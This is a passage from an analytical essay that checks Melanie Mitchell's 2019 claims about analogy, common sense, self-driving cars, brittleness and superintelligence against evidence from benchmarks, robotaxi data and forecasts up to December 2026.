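Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a solver with a 90 percent chance of passing each of five independent tasks will pass all five only 59 percent of the time. People would lose points for the same reason, but the study doesn't formally compare them with the models. A more telling result is that a model's answers often contradicted one another. When a model had written a correct program for a published puzzle but failed one of three other parts, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21 percent of the time. Most of the models ran at low effort, however, and higher effort might have prevented some of these mistakes.

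In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) found similar unevenness in models that anyone can download. They generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent. A person who has understood the rule "remove the top and bottom shapes" should rarely apply it correctly to one grid and incorrectly to the next, though the study did not test people.

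The researchers also looked at the model's internal activity after it read the examples. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as moving or recoloring an object, tended to produce similar activity even when the grids looked different. The researchers took this as a sign of stable abstractions. They did not test whether the model uses these patterns to solve the puzzles, so the evidence is correlational.

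The strongest models of late 2026 have done far better on the official successors to ARC. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported that o3 scored 3 percent on that harder set of grid puzzles. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed puzzles with interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that at the benchmark's release in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent.

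By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard test setup and 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the 100 percent score, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), he reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard setup. The standard scores are the fairer comparison between companies. Even these are hard to reconcile with the idea that machines can only repeat what they have seen, though they don't show whether the models solve the environments as people do.

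### Common sense and the photograph of the scale

One of the book's examples of common sense is a photograph of a man weighing himself while President Obama, behind him, secretly presses a foot on the scale. No system in 2019 could explain why the onlookers are laughing, which requires knowing that pressing on a scale raises the reading, that the man hasn't noticed, and that people don't usually like to weigh more than they expected.

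The same photograph would be a poor test of a current model, because people have discussed it online for years and the model may have been trained on the explanation. A better test, following the logic of the reordered alphabet, would use a newly staged photograph in which a prankster quietly lifts the man's backpack, so that the reading goes down instead of up. A model that had only learned the famous joke would probably answer that the man seems heavier.

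The grid puzzles test only the small part of common sense that concerns objects and where they are. On these puzzles, the 2025 models did much better when given numbers than when given pictures, whereas a child learns about objects by seeing and handling them. But the story questions that Mitchell credits ChatGPT with answering are closer to what the book said machines could not do.

### Mitchell's view in 2026

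In March 2026 Mitchell still thought something was missing from large language models. She said that making sense of the world and dealing with novelty takes a world model, or a collection of them, and that analogy is part of this. A world model is an internal picture of how things behave that a person or machine can use to predict what will happen. "I don't think large language models yet have that kind of capacity," she told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*. The November scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar environments seriously challenge her view about novelty. They challenge her view about world models less, because we can't tell from a high score what kind of world model, if any, the system used.

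In her August 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell argued that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and wants to adapt the methods that psychologists use on babies and animals, which can't explain their own thinking either. One example in the interview is a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Investigators found that the horse was reacting to small, unconscious movements by its questioners, and that it failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Reordering an alphabet or moving a blank cell is the same kind of check, because it removes a cue that a solver might be using and leaves the rest of the problem intact.

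### Verdicts

- Analogy and abstraction, as performance: partly held at the end of 2025. The best reasoning models matched people on grid puzzles given as numbers but fell far behind on the same puzzles given as pictures. By December 2026 the claim was overtaken, because models could work out the rules of most of the unfamiliar environments in ARC-AGI-3.
- Analogy and abstraction, as a humanlike mechanism: partly held. Models relied on unintended rules more often than people did, and in 2026 some still contradicted rules they had stated correctly. But most of o3's correct answers in 2025 came with the intended abstraction, so the difference from people is one of degree.
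- Common sense: partly held at the end of 2025. Models could answer everyday questions about written stories that the systems of 2019 could not, while their grasp of simple objects in pictures remained poor. The book's further claim, that machines would not reach human performance without common sense, is not testable as stated until there is an agreed way to tell whether a machine has it.

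## Systems at work: self-driving cars and the limits of deep learning

Driving tests common sense in a way that puzzles can't, because a car has to respond to whatever is on the road. Mitchell told Carroll in 2019, as one example, that a computer has no way of knowing that a snowman beside the road isn't alive and won't step into traffic.

Any one event like this is rare, but there are so many kinds that every car will eventually meet some of them. In December 2019, on The Jim Rutt Show's *Melanie Mitchell on the Elements of AI*, Mitchell explained why this "long tail" is a particular problem for deep learning. A car's vision system learns from millions of examples in which people have labeled the dogs, stop signs and pedestrians. It learns little about things that hardly ever appear in those examples, whereas a person can fall back on knowledge from the rest of life.

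Making the car more cautious replaces one kind of crash with another. Engineers have to choose how certain the software must be of an obstacle before the car brakes. Mitchell described this trade-off in an April 2021 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Melanie Mitchell Takes AI Research Back to Its Roots*. If the threshold is low, the car keeps stopping for nothing and other drivers rear-end it, but if it is high, the car may hit someone, as an Uber test car did in Arizona. Human drivers know that they can run over a tumbleweed but not a cinder block.

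### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering association, defines six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. At level 4, the system does all the driving and can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, but only within set limits, such as a mapped area or certain weather. At level 5, it can drive anywhere a competent person could.

The book's claim that self-driving cars still needed humans in the loop in crowded cities concerns level 4, because a city is a limited area. Mitchell's argument to Rutt about strange events concerned level 5, which she said did not exist. In the same interview, she predicted that companies would redefine "self-driving" to mean cars that run only in fully mapped parts of a city, perhaps with limits on where pedestrians can go, and not in all weather.

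Mitchell asks in the book's last chapter how soon self-driving cars will be commonplace, according to *Week 14*, a Swarthmore course page. The reviews and extracts used for her other claims do not include her answer, so it is unconfirmed and unscored.

Mitchell was right about the optimists. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) cites two predictions that did not come true: one in a 2016 headline that there would be 10 million self-driving cars by 2020, and Elon Musk's in 2019 that there would be over a million within a year.

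### Driverless taxis

Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. By the end of 2025 it also carried paying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By September 2026 it was in 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). That month it completed 1,528,823 rides in California alone, or about 51,000 a day, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

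The best safety comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the crashes Waymo had reported to the federal regulator over 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates on similar roads in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes.

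Deaths are still too rare to compare in this way. Waymo had driven 200 million miles without a driver by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Rutt put the American death rate at roughly one per 80 million miles. At that rate, only two or three deaths would be expected over the distance Waymo had driven.

In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo reported 201 collisions in California, or 6.0 per million miles. It had reported 291 in the previous quarter, when it drove fewer miles. These figures include any contact, however minor, so they are useful for tracking Waymo over time but not for comparing it with human drivers, who rarely report minor contact.

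The service still employs people to help the cars. Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's self-driving software until 2022, argued in an October 2025 interview that companies had partly moved the human out of sight instead of removing them. Strange Cosmos' *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, which draws on the same interview, concludes that Waymo's cars aren't fully autonomous. According to Hubbard, Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter, about four times per hundred rides or once every 200 miles. Waymo has said that these workers give the car information and advice but don't take over the driving. The cars do depend on people, but they need far less than the constant help that would have supported the book's claim.

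Tesla's service was weaker evidence against Mitchell. When it began in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat to monitor the car, and paid rides still had these monitors at the end of the year.

### Failures on rare events

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, failed on the kind of event Mitchell had in mind. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver who had seen her fall would have known not to move. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, the company halted its driverless cars nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

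Waymo's cars have had trouble with a more ordinary situation, stopping for school buses. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around one. Waymo issued a recall and told the agency that it had updated the software on every affected car by November 17, 2025.

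A year later, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports, the agency opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The agency has not concluded that the fix was inadequate. Waymo was also driving much more by then, so more incidents need not mean a higher rate. The company says it has had no citations since March. Still, stopped school buses are common and the rule for them is clear, and it is troubling that incidents continued after an update meant to prevent them.

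### Does full autonomy need common sense?

According to a passage from the book's Spanish edition, listed on Goodreads, many people think AI systems can't be trusted with full autonomy in complex situations until they have humanlike common sense. Waymo's success doesn't refute this view, since its cars drive only in set areas and sometimes need help. In October 2026 Waymo was still expanding piece by piece, adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

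It does refute the stronger idea that regular driving in a busy city is impossible without such common sense. A car with laser sensors can detect a solid object in its way without identifying it, so it can slow down and steer around a snowman with no concept of a snowman. If it gets stuck, it can stop and request help. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who is also skeptical of AI forecasts, had already argued that driving doesn't require human-level intelligence, although a machine that had it ought to be able to drive.

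It is unclear how much further this approach can go. In August 2026 Waymo (2026) described a system with a fast part for immediate control and a slower part for reasoning about rare, complex situations. The slower part uses vision-language models, which learn from images and text. If the cars turn out to need these models, Mitchell was right that handling the long tail of rare situations requires broad knowledge of the world, but the cars would be getting that knowledge from the kind of training she doubted could provide it.

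### Labeled data and transfer

The driving systems of 2019 depended on huge numbers of labels made by people. The book describes companies that supplied them, including one that advertised annotators who specialized in autonomous driving. Labeling was expensive, and depending on it made the long tail of rare situations harder to handle, because nobody can label an event that no camera has recorded.

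Language models avoided the need for human labels because they learn by predicting the next word in a text, and the text itself supplies the right answer. People still write and rate answers later in training, but most of what a model learns comes from the unlabeled text.

This also changed the argument about transfer. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, mastered chess and shogi as well as Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. A language model uses the same weights to translate, summarize and write programs, because predicting the next word across many kinds of text involves all of these tasks. A user can also describe a new task, or give a few examples of it, and the model can often do it without any change to its weights.

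Yet Mitchell still listed generalization and learning from a few examples as major open challenges in slides for a January 2022 talk, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. She had a point, since a model may be good at two tasks only because its training text covered both. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence of transfer because its environments were unfamiliar. By late 2026 it was no longer reasonable to say that these systems could not transfer skills at all, even if people do it more reliably.

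### Brittleness

The book's most striking examples of brittleness are altered photographs. In one that Kassan reproduces, a network identifies a school bus as an ostrich, although the picture looks unchanged to a person. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error. To alter a photograph, an attacker usually keeps the weights fixed and calculates how to change each pixel to make "ostrich" more probable. Each change is tiny, but together they can change the network's answer.

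Reasoning models have a similar weakness. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev et al., 2025) tested the effect of adding irrelevant sentences to math problems. One such sentence, which said that cats sleep for most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The models may still have solved most of the problems, since a low error rate can double and remain low. But a person who could solve the problem would probably just be puzzled by the remark.

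The failures continued in 2026, when models scored low on PotARCin's new grid puzzles. Larger models and longer reasoning have made many failures rarer but not eliminated them, so the book's question of whether such systems must always be brittle remains open.

### Superintelligence on the horizon

In 2019, Mitchell did not believe that superintelligence was "anywhere on the horizon". She was not sure what the word meant, and told Carroll that no machine then had the concepts to do science in any meaningful way.

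At the end of 2025 her forecast looked safe. The Remote Labor Index tests how often AI agents can complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). It still fell short on more than half of the projects, but few measures of practical work have changed so quickly.

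AI advanced even further in mathematics. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central problems, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. Neither contamination nor a lucky shortcut can explain the success, because there was no existing proof to copy and the proof-checking language Lean verified the argument.

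In her 2021 paper, Mitchell listed complex mathematics among the things that are relatively easy for machines. But her example that year, on The Jim Rutt Show's *Melanie Mitchell on Why AI is Hard*, was symbolic integration, which programs can do by following known rules. Finding a proof that experts had failed to find for 35 years is very different. If mathematics counts as science, that proof makes what she told Carroll out of date.

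AI models did less well at ordinary office research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks drawn from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for first attempts and miss the most important findings. This unevenness fits Mitchell's view that a brilliant result in one area does not necessarily mean general intelligence.

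In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project nevertheless put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. All of them think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. These forecasts can't prove that superintelligence is near, but together with the proof and the freelance results, they make "not anywhere on the horizon" very hard to defend as a description of December 2026. The phrase is easier to defend as a judgment about 2019, though less so if superintelligence arrives within a decade of the book's publication.

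### Mitchell and other forecasters

In a 2021 paper, Mitchell explained why she expected progress to be slow. She argued that people mistake success on a narrow task for a step toward general intelligence, assume that what is easy for humans is easy for machines, use words such as "understand" too freely, and treat intelligence as separate from the body. Her examples of overconfidence included a 2008 prediction by Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. His date was too early, but it may be off by only a few years if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right.

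She also expected AI's cycle of booms and "winters", when funding dries up, to continue. No winter had come by December 2026. In March 2026, when Riley asked how she felt about the surge of interest in AI, Mitchell said it was surprising "how fast this stuff has taken off". She was conceding something about the pace, but the question was about public enthusiasm, and she stressed that researchers still disagreed about when human-level AI would come.

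In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 percent by September. Mitchell's warning that people "overestimate AI advances" was right about the self-driving cars promised for 2020, but wrong about most of the forecasts Todd checked.

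### Verdicts

- Self-driving cars in crowded cities: overtaken by the end of 2025. Waymo ran regular paid rides with nobody at the wheel and had fewer injury crashes than people, though its cars still needed occasional remote help.
- Full autonomy requires common sense: not testable as stated. No car can yet drive everywhere, and there is no agreed test of common sense.
- Dependence on human-labeled data: overtaken. Language models learn mostly from unlabeled text.
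- No transfer between tasks: still true of AlphaGo, but overtaken as a general claim about deep learning. It was in doubt by 2025, and the 2026 results on unfamiliar environments settled it.
- Brittleness: held at the end of 2025 and still held in December 2026, although many failures had become rarer.
- Superintelligence: held at the end of 2025. By December 2026 it only partly held, because no such system existed but there was serious evidence that one might be near.
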